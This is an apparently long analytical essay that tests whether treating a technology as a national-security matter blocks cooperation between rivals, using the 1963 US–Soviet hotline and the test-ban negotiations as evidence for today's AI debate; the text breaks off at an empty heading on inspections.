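# Security framing and US–Soviet nuclear risk reduction: what the Cold War record implies for AI

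## What does it mean to treat something as a security matter, and why might that block cooperation?

Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that security institutions should handle with exceptional means. Governments have always framed armies and borders this way. Since the 1940s they have done the same with particular technologies, nuclear weapons above all, and in recent years artificial intelligence (AI). Many critics argue that once a government treats a technology as a matter of national security, it can no longer cooperate with a rival over it, even where both would gain.

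The Cold War is an obvious test of whether security framing blocks cooperation. No technology has had a stronger security framing than nuclear weapons, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated to reduce the risks. In 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct communications link, and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which confined their nuclear tests to underground sites. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. American officials also shared information about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. From 1991 the Nunn–Lugar programme spent American money on securing and dismantling the weapons of a collapsing Soviet state. Other attempts at cooperation failed. Whether these five measures refute the critics of security framing depends on the critics' exact claims, which differ.

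### Two arsenals

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Both then built hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful, and missiles that could reach the other country in about half an hour. By the mid-1980s they held more than 60,000 warheads between them. Neither could stop more than a fraction of an attack, so each relied on deterrence, trying to dissuade the other from attacking by keeping enough weapons to strike back after being hit first.

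Deterrence gave the United States and the Soviet Union a shared problem. A threat to strike back is only credible if the forces behind it can fire quickly, and forces that can fire quickly are easier to set off by mistake. War could begin because of a malfunction or false alarm, because someone with access to a weapon used it without an order, or because leaders in a crisis misread each other's precautions as preparations to attack. In November 1979, data from a training exercise reached the live warning system of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack until officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing.

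Governments had broadly three ways of dealing with nuclear weapons. Disarmament means getting rid of them, ideally all of them. Arms control leaves arsenals in place but limits the number, type or testing of weapons. Risk reduction makes accidental, unauthorized or unintended war less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals, so two states can practise it while both build more missiles. The categories overlap, and some writers count risk reduction as a branch of arms control. The distinction matters here because a state that would never give up a weapon may still welcome the other side fitting its own weapons with locks against unauthorized use.

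### Who speaks, who listens, what follows

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept a security framing. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out its parts in *Security* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. They asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue, rather than how large the threat is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the book, notes that many more people die in traffic than in terrorist attacks, yet since September 2001 governments have treated terrorism as the mortal threat and accepted traffic deaths as a fact of life.

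Securitization starts when a securitizing actor, usually a government, a minister or a member of some other elite, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is most often the state, though the three scholars also allow for an industry, a national identity or an animal species. The declaration is a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. That audience may be the voting public or a small circle of fellow officials. The actor can then take emergency measures that ordinary rules would forbid or slow down, such as going to war or suspending civil rights. The three scholars describe securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

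The early Cold War fits this scheme fairly well. Leaders in both countries declared that their state and its way of life might not survive, the people whose consent they needed agreed, and both governments then spent enormous sums on secret laboratories.

The scheme draws on the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language: some utterances do something as well as describing something, as when a person makes a promise or names a ship. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that an official who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. That essay strongly emphasized elites, and Wæver wrote that an issue is a security problem when they declare it to be one. The 1998 book gives the audience a larger role, which scholars have argued about ever since. *Concepts of politics in securitization studies* (Gad and Petersen, 2011) reviewed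 83 journal articles on the theory. Some of the scholars reviewed wanted firmer criteria for when a securitizing move has succeeded, and others thought that the daily routine of bureaucracies produces security as much as speech does. The second criticism is relevant to nuclear weapons because much of the business took place before a tiny audience of people with clearances. A historian who wants to know whether an issue had a security framing should therefore look at who had custody of it and what they classified, as well as the speeches.

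Desecuritization moves an issue out of the sphere of security and back into ordinary politics, where people can argue about it and trade it off against other things they want. Wæver preferred this, calling for "less security, more politics!", and he read détente, the easing of East–West tension in Europe, as a negotiated version of it. He also held that nobody can leave the security sphere by talking more about security. If he is right, rivals cooperate more as they treat fewer issues as security matters, and a security establishment (the armed forces, defence and intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and the officials who direct them) would be an unlikely source of cooperation.

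### Framing the rival and framing the danger

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, used the term macrosecuritization for security framings that present humanity, or some other group larger than a single country, as needing protection. Such framings are not always peaceful. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) lists both the Cold War and the discourse against nuclear weapons among the examples scholars usually give. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend a whole civilization against the other, while campaigners against nuclear weapons claimed to defend everyone against the bomb.

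A textbook chapter from E-International Relations reduces securitization to three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom? The present argument over AI is mostly about "for whom", the nation or humanity, but for US–Soviet relations "from what" is at least as important. A speaker may frame the rival, naming the other state as the threat, or frame the danger, naming an event that would harm both states, such as accidental war. The theory's vocabulary tends to hide this distinction. An American general who fears a mistaken Soviet missile launch may care only about American lives, which makes his referent object, the thing to be protected, entirely national. But he fears an event, and the Soviet officials who could make it less likely have their own reasons to do so.

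Wæver observed, however, that security developed as a field of contests between wills, in which one state tries to override another's sovereignty, so threats that nobody intends fit it poorly. In 2024 Gideon Futerman, who writes on extreme risks from AI, imagined a country building a coal plant near a border, with smoke that kills ten of the neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five, the neighbour might seriously consider bombing the launch site. Buzan and Wæver add that states easily construct each other as threats but struggle to find audiences for wider threats.

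Accidental nuclear war is unintended, like the harm from a coal plant, but the weapon belongs to an enemy who could also fire it deliberately. A worried official can go from thinking the enemy's system might fail to thinking the enemy is reckless, or even that it would attack and call it a failure. AI carries the same risk. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that where trust is low, people may mistake a malfunctioning system for a coordinated attack.

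### Four ways the framing might block a deal

Secrecy is the most obvious of them. Emergency measures usually include the right to withhold information, but parties to an agreement need to know something about what they are agreeing on. A government that classifies the number of its warheads, or how it guards them, cannot easily promise anything about either. It will resist letting the other side verify compliance, because inspectors who can count the warheads may learn where to target them. Secrecy also changes who takes part in decisions. Futerman points to the atomic scientists of the 1940s, who lost their influence over the bomb once the national security establishment took control of it.

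Officials responsible for a state's survival apply worst-case reasoning to whatever information they get. They ask what a rival could do with a capability, because misjudging its intentions could be fatal. This leads to what theorists since John Herz in 1950 have called the security dilemma, in which one state strengthens itself for defence, another cannot tell this from preparation for attack and arms in reply, and both end up less safe. To officials who reason this way, even an offer to cooperate looks like a trap. They might suspect, for example, that the Soviets were proposing a test ban because they had just finished their own tests.

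Concern with relative gains can also block cooperation. In ordinary commerce, a firm accepts a deal that makes it richer, even if its partner gains more. A state that fears for its survival may refuse, because the partner could turn the surplus into weapons. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, k is the state's sensitivity to gaps between the two, and U is the deal's overall value to the state. If a deal brings one state 5 and its rival 8, the first state values it at 5 − 3k, so it signs if k is below 5/3 and refuses if k is above that. On this view, security framing raises k, which makes a state more likely to refuse a deal that benefits its rival more.

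Critics of security framing seldom mention that, under this formula, a measure that helps both sides equally keeps its full value however hostile the two governments are. When the gains are equal, W − V is zero and k drops out. A line for warning each other of accidents may come close to equal gains, but a shared weapons programme does not. But officials have to estimate W, the rival's gain. Secrecy hides the evidence, and their habit of assuming the worst pushes the estimate up.

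The last mechanism is domestic politics. A leader who has persuaded the public that a rival threatens the nation's existence must later explain to them why he is signing an agreement with it. Opponents at home will call the agreement appeasement, and they can quote the leader's own description of the threat. Xiao argues similarly that, in AI, talk of a race makes it hard to propose joint measures without seeming to concede an advantage.

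### The claim in the debate over AI

Futerman was criticizing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* circulated widely in the summer of 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within about a decade. He argued that the United States must build it before China does, partly because he thought it could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner presented this argument as realism, but Futerman called it a securitizing move that helps bring about the race he claimed to describe.

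As part of his evidence, Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found that three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to the human species. He also cited Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis compared great-power responses to a series of global threats and found that appeals to humanity tended to fail where appeals to the nation won. Futerman argued that if the same happens with AI, the issue will be handled in secret and supremacy will replace safety as the aim. He also argued that states that believe they are in a race will lack the trust needed for any joint project or moratorium. He wanted governments to treat AI itself as the threat and humanity as the thing to protect.

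Word counts are weak evidence for a framing, though the quotations Futerman sets beside them mostly support him. A more serious weakness is the definition he borrowed from Sears, who uses "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where somebody frames an issue as a threat to humanity and states do not respond sufficiently to the danger. Futerman wrote that a victory for the national framing was therefore dangerous "definitionally". When a reader objected that one cannot prove facts about the world by definition, Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly. The objection applies to any test of the claim, because a framing defined by its bad results will be found to have bad results.

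Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026) that American policy moved in stages from seeing AI as a general-purpose technology to making it a national security priority, and that this change eroded trust. Xiao writes that each government may understand the risks well enough, but it first judges every proposal politically by asking, "Does it advantage the other side?" This question reflects the relative-gains mechanism. Xiao treats Chinese suspicion mainly as a response to American policy, as one would expect from a Beijing institute, and largely leaves out China's own security thinking.

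Xiao thinks strategic trust is out of reach for now, but that narrow, technical cooperation is still possible: exchanging information on AI failures and accidents, agreeing on baseline safety principles for high-risk uses, and keeping channels open for a crisis. Western officials tend to think that rules and transparency build trust over time, Xiao writes, whereas in Chinese diplomatic culture trust more often has to come before cooperation. This difference is relevant to any attempt to repeat the Cold War's successes.

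*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), published in a Colombian journal, is a third statement of the claim. It coded 25 American texts, from executive orders to newspaper articles, and found two framings. The threat framing identifies an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action, while the risk framing describes diffuse harms and calls for standing regulation. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67 per cent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34 per cent regulation, and China appeared 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. This comparison cannot show that the framing causes the policy, because the two documents had different purposes and a defence commission will talk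 about defence. It does show that one government can use both framings for the same technology within a few years.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the language of risk because they expect it to support longer-lasting cooperation. They warn that national framing feeds competition, makes states less careful and makes agreements harder, though not impossible, to reach.

### Why a general might want the agreement

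Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also give some support to the view that a security framing need not block cooperation. Some national security measures protect everybody, whatever the motive behind them. A government that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens may force its own developers to add safeguards, which makes foreigners safer too. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only afterwards negotiated the convention that bans them. The two conclude that the effect of a security framing depends less on whom it is supposed to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures follow.

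The argument becomes stronger when the subject is accidental war. Security officials are responsible for preventing their country's destruction, and a missile launched by mistake is as destructive as one launched on purpose, so faults in the enemy's weapons are their problem too. They know more than any diplomat about how such weapons fail, because they have watched their own fail. They also command the ships, crews and codes whose behaviour an agreement would have to change, so a promise made without their consent would mean little. And they can protect politicians at home, because a treaty that the generals endorse is hard to denounce as surrender. American strategists such as Thomas Schelling, who worked out the idea of arms control around 1960, began from the premise that enemies who can destroy each other share an interest in not doing so by mistake, and can cooperate on that while remaining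 enemies.

Taking an issue out of security does not always help it either, because in ordinary politics it has to wait its turn. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics of the Copenhagen School want climate change treated as a security matter because they think nothing else would mobilize the resources. One reader who replied to Futerman argued similarly that opposition to any sensible AI measure had become so strong in American politics that national security officials might be the only people able to get past it.

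The weakness in this argument is that these officials always have other motives besides preventing accidents. A general who fears an accident also wants more missiles than the enemy, and wants them ready to fire. He may prefer the enemy's forces to be a little afraid of their own equipment. Only historical cases can show when the fear of an accident outweighs the wish for an advantage.

### Three versions of the claim

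The strong version holds that once governments frame a technology as a matter of national security, they cannot cooperate with their rival on it. Futerman comes close to this view on large joint projects. A single agreement on the technology itself would refute the strong version if both governments signed and kept it while still treating the technology as a matter of survival, and if their security establishments took part. Defenders could reply that the issue must have stopped being a security matter shortly before the signing. To rule out that reply, the evidence of framing has to be independent of the outcome. It can come from who controlled the technology, how much about it was secret, and what officials told each other in private about the enemy.

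In the middle version, rivals can still cooperate, but only on measures that don't require either side to give up an advantage it wants. This is roughly Xiao's position, and it is what Grieco's formula predicts when k is high. Evidence against it would be a security establishment that gave up something it valued, such as a weapon it wanted to test or knowledge it wanted to keep, while the rivalry continued. Here too, knowing the outcome can bias the test, since almost any signed agreement can look convenient for both parties in hindsight. The useful documents are those written before the signature, in which a military service says what it expects to lose.

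The weak version, close to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells maintain, is that security framing makes cooperation slower to achieve and easier to break. A handful of successes cannot refute it, because a hotline that took years to agree on is still a success. Agreements would count against it if they came quickly because soldiers and weapons scientists handled them, or if they outlasted crises in which ordinary diplomatic and commercial ties broke down. This version is the hardest to test because it requires comparisons with similar issues that stayed in ordinary politics, and there are hardly any for nuclear weapons. The test must also include failures, since five measures picked because they worked cannot show how often the same officials, with the same fears, refused to cooperate.

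## Why did Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and what did it do?

The hotline agreement was the first between the United States and the Soviet Union about the danger of nuclear war. They signed it on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when their leaders had struggled to get letters to each other in time.

### Letters during the missile crisis

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles, and ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. The two men bargained for most of a week while their forces stood on alert.

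During the Cuban missile crisis, no line connected Kennedy's and Khrushchev's offices, so most of their letters went through diplomats. Staff translated and encoded each letter, and staff at the other end decoded it and took it to the White House. In JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says this could take up to 24 hours. Time reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken seven hours. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter of about 3,000 words offering a settlement. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, a history of the equipment, the Americans needed roughly 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it.

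They had barely prepared an answer the next morning when a second, harsher letter arrived. Khrushchev now also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey, and to save time he had the letter read out on Radio Moscow. Kennedy ignored it and answered the first. His brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would soon be removed anyway, as the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. On 28 October Khrushchev announced, again over public radio, that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

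In Plokhy's account, the two letters contradicted each other because Khrushchev increased his demands after deciding that the Americans had lost their nerve. A faster line would have delivered both letters sooner without preventing the contradiction, but it would have let Kennedy ask which one stood. It would also have kept the bargaining private. On the radio, Khrushchev had to state his terms in front of his allies and the whole world, which made them harder to soften.

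### Supporters and opponents

The idea of a direct link was several years old by 1963. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss safeguards against surprise attack, without result, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) dates the first unsuccessful proposal for a link to the same year. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Khrushchev and President Eisenhower to set up a telephone line, with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Thousands of readers joined his campaign. According to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher 1990), Gorkin also appealed personally to Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev, and all three publicly endorsed the idea.

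Thomas Schelling made the strategic argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960): "The point is that accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm or a stray missile leads to war only if somebody decides to attack because of it. A leader might do so if he believes that striking first is much better than striking second, and that the enemy believes this too. The danger therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do in the minutes after an accident. A government that can quickly tell its enemy that an accident has happened, and that it knows it was an accident, gives the enemy a reason to wait. Schelling also worried about the aftermath, when both sides would be on high alert and neither would want to stand down first. They would need a way to quickly negotiate standing down together.

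Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from the autumn of 1960 (reprinted in 2005), proposed settling such procedures in advance, starting with "who gets in touch with whom". He did not expect the two sides to trust each other, and thought pretending to would only obscure their common interest. He even suggested stationing Russians around the United States so that, in an emergency, they could report home that the Americans were not preparing to attack.

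By 1961 Schelling was working for the Defense Department, and he took the idea of a rapid link to Henry Owen, a policy planner at the State Department. Owen persuaded Gerard Smith, the head of the planning staff, who became its main advocate inside the government. Some State Department officials feared that the president would talk to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, warned of Russian tricks. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, organized letters against the plan. This account of the plan's supporters and opponents comes from Thacher, an American army colonel, who took it from a 1985 book by the negotiation scholar William Ury.

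Only the chairman and the Birch Society objected because they saw the Soviet Union as a danger. The diplomats were protecting their own role in foreign policy, and they might have objected as strongly to a direct line to a friendly capital. It is much less clear who in the Soviet government argued for or against the link, although Crypto Museum reports that military advisers on both sides disliked the idea of their leaders talking directly.

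Negotiations stalled because the Soviets would accept faster communications between leaders only as part of a plan for general disarmament, though both governments had included them in their 1962 disarmament proposals. Kennedy also seemed lukewarm. When a reporter asked him in July 1962 about a direct telephone line to Khrushchev, he replied that the problem was not communications but "a difference of viewpoint", according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*.

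Three months later the missile crisis changed both governments' positions. On 12 December 1962 the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". It proposed adopting the paper's measures together or separately, and on 5 April 1963 the Soviets accepted the communications link alone. Negotiators held nineteen sessions between 6 May and 20 June, then signed the agreement.

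American officials justified the link entirely by the danger it addressed. In the working paper they warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". Kennedy said in a speech on 10 June that the link would help both sides avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step". None of them claimed that the Soviet Union had become less of a threat, and supporting the link did not require believing that it had.

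### Three paragraphs and an annex

In the three-paragraph *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the two governments agreed to set up a link "for use in time of emergency", to keep it working on their own territory, and to deliver any message promptly to their head of government. Neither the memorandum nor its technical annex uses the word "nuclear" or defines an emergency. The Americans had argued in their working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. Leaving out a definition also meant that neither side had to admit which accidents it feared in its own forces.

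Messages went by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco carried technical traffic between the operators and served as a backup if the cable failed. The backup was important because a sudden silence during a crisis could look deliberate. A Danish bulldozer driver reportedly cut the cable in April 1965, and a manhole fire in Maryland interrupted a circuit the next month. On other occasions, a Finnish farmer and a Soviet freighter also caused interruptions.

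The governments chose teleprinters, machines that type out text sent by wire, instead of the telephone that Gorkin had wanted and popular culture later imagined. Time reported that Kennedy feared a few heated words on the telephone might lead to war. A written message gives the recipient time to translate it accurately and consult advisers, and it leaves a record of what the sender said. The line carried 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter would have taken about 45 minutes to arrive.

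Each side wrote its hotline messages in its own language and left translation to the recipient. A leader therefore never had to compose a delicate message in a foreign language, and the other side's translators worked from the original words. Because each country needed machines that could print the other's alphabet, each supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters and a year's spare parts, free of charge.

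The hotline's cable crossed several other countries, so the two governments encrypted the messages with one-time tape. The sender combines each letter of the message with a random letter from a tape, and the recipient uses an identical tape to remove the random letter. A teleprinter letter is five on-or-off signals. If the letter is 10110 and the tape reads 01101, the machine changes each signal for which the tape has a 1, and sends 11011. The recipient's machine applies 01101 again and recovers 10110. An eavesdropper who sees 11011 learns nothing about the letter, because with a different tape it could stand for any letter. Nobody can break the system as long as the tapes are random, secret and never reused.

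One-time tape also let the two governments encrypt the hotline without revealing secret technology to each other, because its security depends on the tape rather than the machine. Thacher notes that neither government considered using its latest cipher equipment, for fear of showing the other how much it knew. They used Norwegian machines instead, which the Americans supplied to Moscow at Soviet expense. Each government made the tapes for the messages it would send, so neither had to rely on the other to keep its own words secret. Crypto Museum adds that voice encryption good enough for the hotline was barely possible in the 1960s and would have exposed secret technology.

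The line went into service at the end of August 1963. The Americans first sent the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviets replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. Testing never stopped after that. According to *Beyond the Hotline*, a press article from the mid-1980s, an American officer sent a test message every even hour, usually light poetry or prose, and received one from Moscow every odd hour, so a fault could go unnoticed for only an hour or two.

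The American terminal was in a Pentagon command centre that reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose chairman had warned of Russian tricks. Military officers therefore ran the American end of the line, while civilians ran the Soviet end.

### What the line carried

The hotline's first major test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States supported Israel, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message, asking the Americans to join in ending the war. The White House had no terminal yet, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had to order a connection from the Pentagon. Over the following days the two governments exchanged twenty messages.

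Some of the messages did what the hotline's designers had hoped. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, since the Soviets might otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an attack.

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Johnson had assured him that the fighting in Syria was stopping, but Israeli troops were still advancing. Kosygin replied that Johnson's information "is not borne out". He warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act, and its actions "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The confrontation soon passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted.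 Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this moment. Kosygin could have sent his threat through an ambassador, but it would have arrived later, perhaps after the fighting had ended. His first complaint, however, was that Johnson had told him something untrue about an ally Johnson did not control, and no communications system could have fixed that.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he used the line "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency, but the Soviet army stayed for nine years. Neither government used the line in the tense weeks before the 1967 war, when a warning might have been most useful. American officials later found in crises with China that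 a hotline also needs somebody willing to answer.

The hotline was also reportedly used during the Middle East war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982. The American government kept the number of uses secret, at least until 1990, so any list is probably incomplete. The record does not establish Thacher's conclusion that the line helped to deter war, because a crisis that ended peacefully after an exchange of messages might have done so without one. Schelling's own verdict in 1965 was more modest: "The Hot Line is not a great idea, just a good one."

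### Satellites, fax machines and a second channel

On 30 September 1971, the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the commercial Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. These circuits did not depend on cables through other countries, which a bulldozer or a saboteur could cut. Engineers tested the new circuits for almost four years before relying on them in January 1978. Until then they kept the old ones, as the *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link* required. Also on 30 September 1971, the governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. It filled part of the gap left in 1963 by naming some situations in which they would use the hotline. They promised to use the hotline to give advance notice of activities that the other side might misread, such as missile launches.

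The next improvement to the hotline was proposed in 1983, when the Reagan administration was preparing to put new medium-range missiles in Europe and relations with Moscow were as bad as they had been for twenty years. Senators Henry Jackson, Sam Nunn and John Warner had pushed the Defense Department to study ways of controlling a crisis. In April the department recommended adding fax machines to the hotline, creating a separate link between the two militaries, and setting up faster data lines to the embassies. Reagan endorsed all three. The Soviets agreed to the fax machines in July 1984 but refused to discuss the other two. Some analysts suggested that they did not want to appear to be easing tensions while the missiles were arriving, and that they disliked direct contact between the two militaries.

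The fax machines corrected a serious weakness, the slowness of the teleprinters. In the half hour before a missile landed, a teleprinter could send only about 2,000 words, and someone still had to translate them. The fax could send a page in 6 to 15 seconds. American officials noted in their commentary on the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) that leaders could now send maps and charts as well. Schelling had wanted leaders to be able to communicate during a nuclear war so that they could stop it, but in 1991 the strategic analyst Desmond Ball concluded that the hotline, even after both upgrades, was unlikely to survive one.

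Nunn and Warner also wanted a permanent crisis centre in each capital, and in one version of the plan American and Soviet officers would have staffed both together. In September 1987 the two governments agreed on a more modest version, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988. Each country ran its own, the American one under the State Department, and they exchanged faxes over the same satellites as the hotline. The centres handled routine business below the level of the leaders, such as information about arsenals and arrangements for inspections under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. A former embassy officer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) that the hotline could serve in any global crisis, whereas the centres were meant specifically to reduce nuclear risk. Leaders might not use the hotline for years, but the centres were used far more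 often because treaty notifications gave their staff regular work with their counterparts.

### An easy case

The hotline needed almost no verification. Each government could see every hour whether the line worked, and it had little to gain by breaking it, since it would lose the line too. But neither side could confirm that its messages reached the other leader promptly, or tell from the line alone whether a message was true. Miller points out that an aggressor could use a hotline to deceive. Schelling had proposed on-site observers for this reason, but the 1963 agreement did not include them.

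Neither government gave up a weapon, a test or a secret for the hotline, and they split the cost of the cable almost equally. Their gains were also nearly equal, and Grieco's formula predicts that even bitter rivals will reach agreement under that condition.

The hotline is still evidence against the strong version of the critics' claim, which holds that security framing rules out cooperation. Eight months after coming close to nuclear war, and without either side relaxing how it treated its arsenal, the two countries agreed on a measure that the American military itself then operated. Fear of war made the agreement possible after years of disarmament diplomacy had failed to do so. The hotline is much weaker evidence on the middle version, which holds that countries can cooperate only if neither side gives up an advantage. The test ban signed the same summer is more useful there, because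 American generals and weapons scientists expected to lose something by it.

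## How did the American military come to accept the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation now counts 125 parties.

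Three weeks before the signing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against such a treaty. In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they judged that it "would be militarily disadvantageous" and that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. A week after the signing, they recommended that the Senate approve it. By then Kennedy had committed the country to it, and the Chiefs were bargaining over what they would get in return.

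### Fallout

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive particles that drift with the wind and fall to the ground as fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 such explosions between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that released as much energy as fifteen million tons of TNT (fifteen megatons), though its scientists had expected eight. The fallout made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them.

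Protest spread around the world, and Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, endorsed a test ban. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies were raising questions about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

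The Eisenhower administration saw the protest mostly as a diplomatic problem. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Eisenhower told his National Security Council in 1954. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers whether they wanted better weapons "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States".

Some scientists who favoured a ban could also advise the president directly. In 1957 Eisenhower had strengthened his committee of science advisers, which gave him technical advice from outside the weapons laboratories. One member, the physicist Hans Bethe, led a study that concluded in March 1958 that inspectors and instruments could check compliance with a ban. Bethe's panel also expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, which gave Eisenhower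 a military reason to stop testing.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of that month that it was halting its tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop American testing for a year if Moscow and London did the same. Lewis Strauss, until recently chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw this as a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower answered that the commission's policy "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". On 31 October the three governments opened talks in Geneva on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests.

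### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground tests were the main obstacle to an agreement for the next five years. An explosion deep in rock gives off few of the signs that an open-air explosion does. It mainly produces seismic waves, and from far away those of a small explosion look much like those of a small earthquake.

Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that about 170 monitoring stations could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, or five thousand tons of TNT. They left open who would staff the stations and who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

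Within months the Americans withdrew their support for the experts' figures. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests had studied a new series of American underground explosions. It concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than anyone had estimated. The new earthquake estimate was wrong by a large factor. Soviet scientists challenged it at the time, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the error. Critics of security framing argue that secrecy blocks agreements, and here it kept the work from people who could have corrected the estimate.

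Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, showed how a country might cheat by exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity. The blast would lose force in the air inside before reaching the rock, which would weaken the seismic signal. In theory the signal could shrink by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton bomb would look like half a kiloton. Even a ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, a cube 100 metres on each side. An expert panel thought this impractical but could not fault the theory.

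In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, combined the two findings for him. Unless inspectors visited every Soviet tremor equivalent to half a kiloton, about 1,715 a year, they would have a negligible chance of catching even one in a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". This worst-case calculation rested on the mistaken earthquake figures and on a hole that nobody had shown to be practical.

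### The number of inspections

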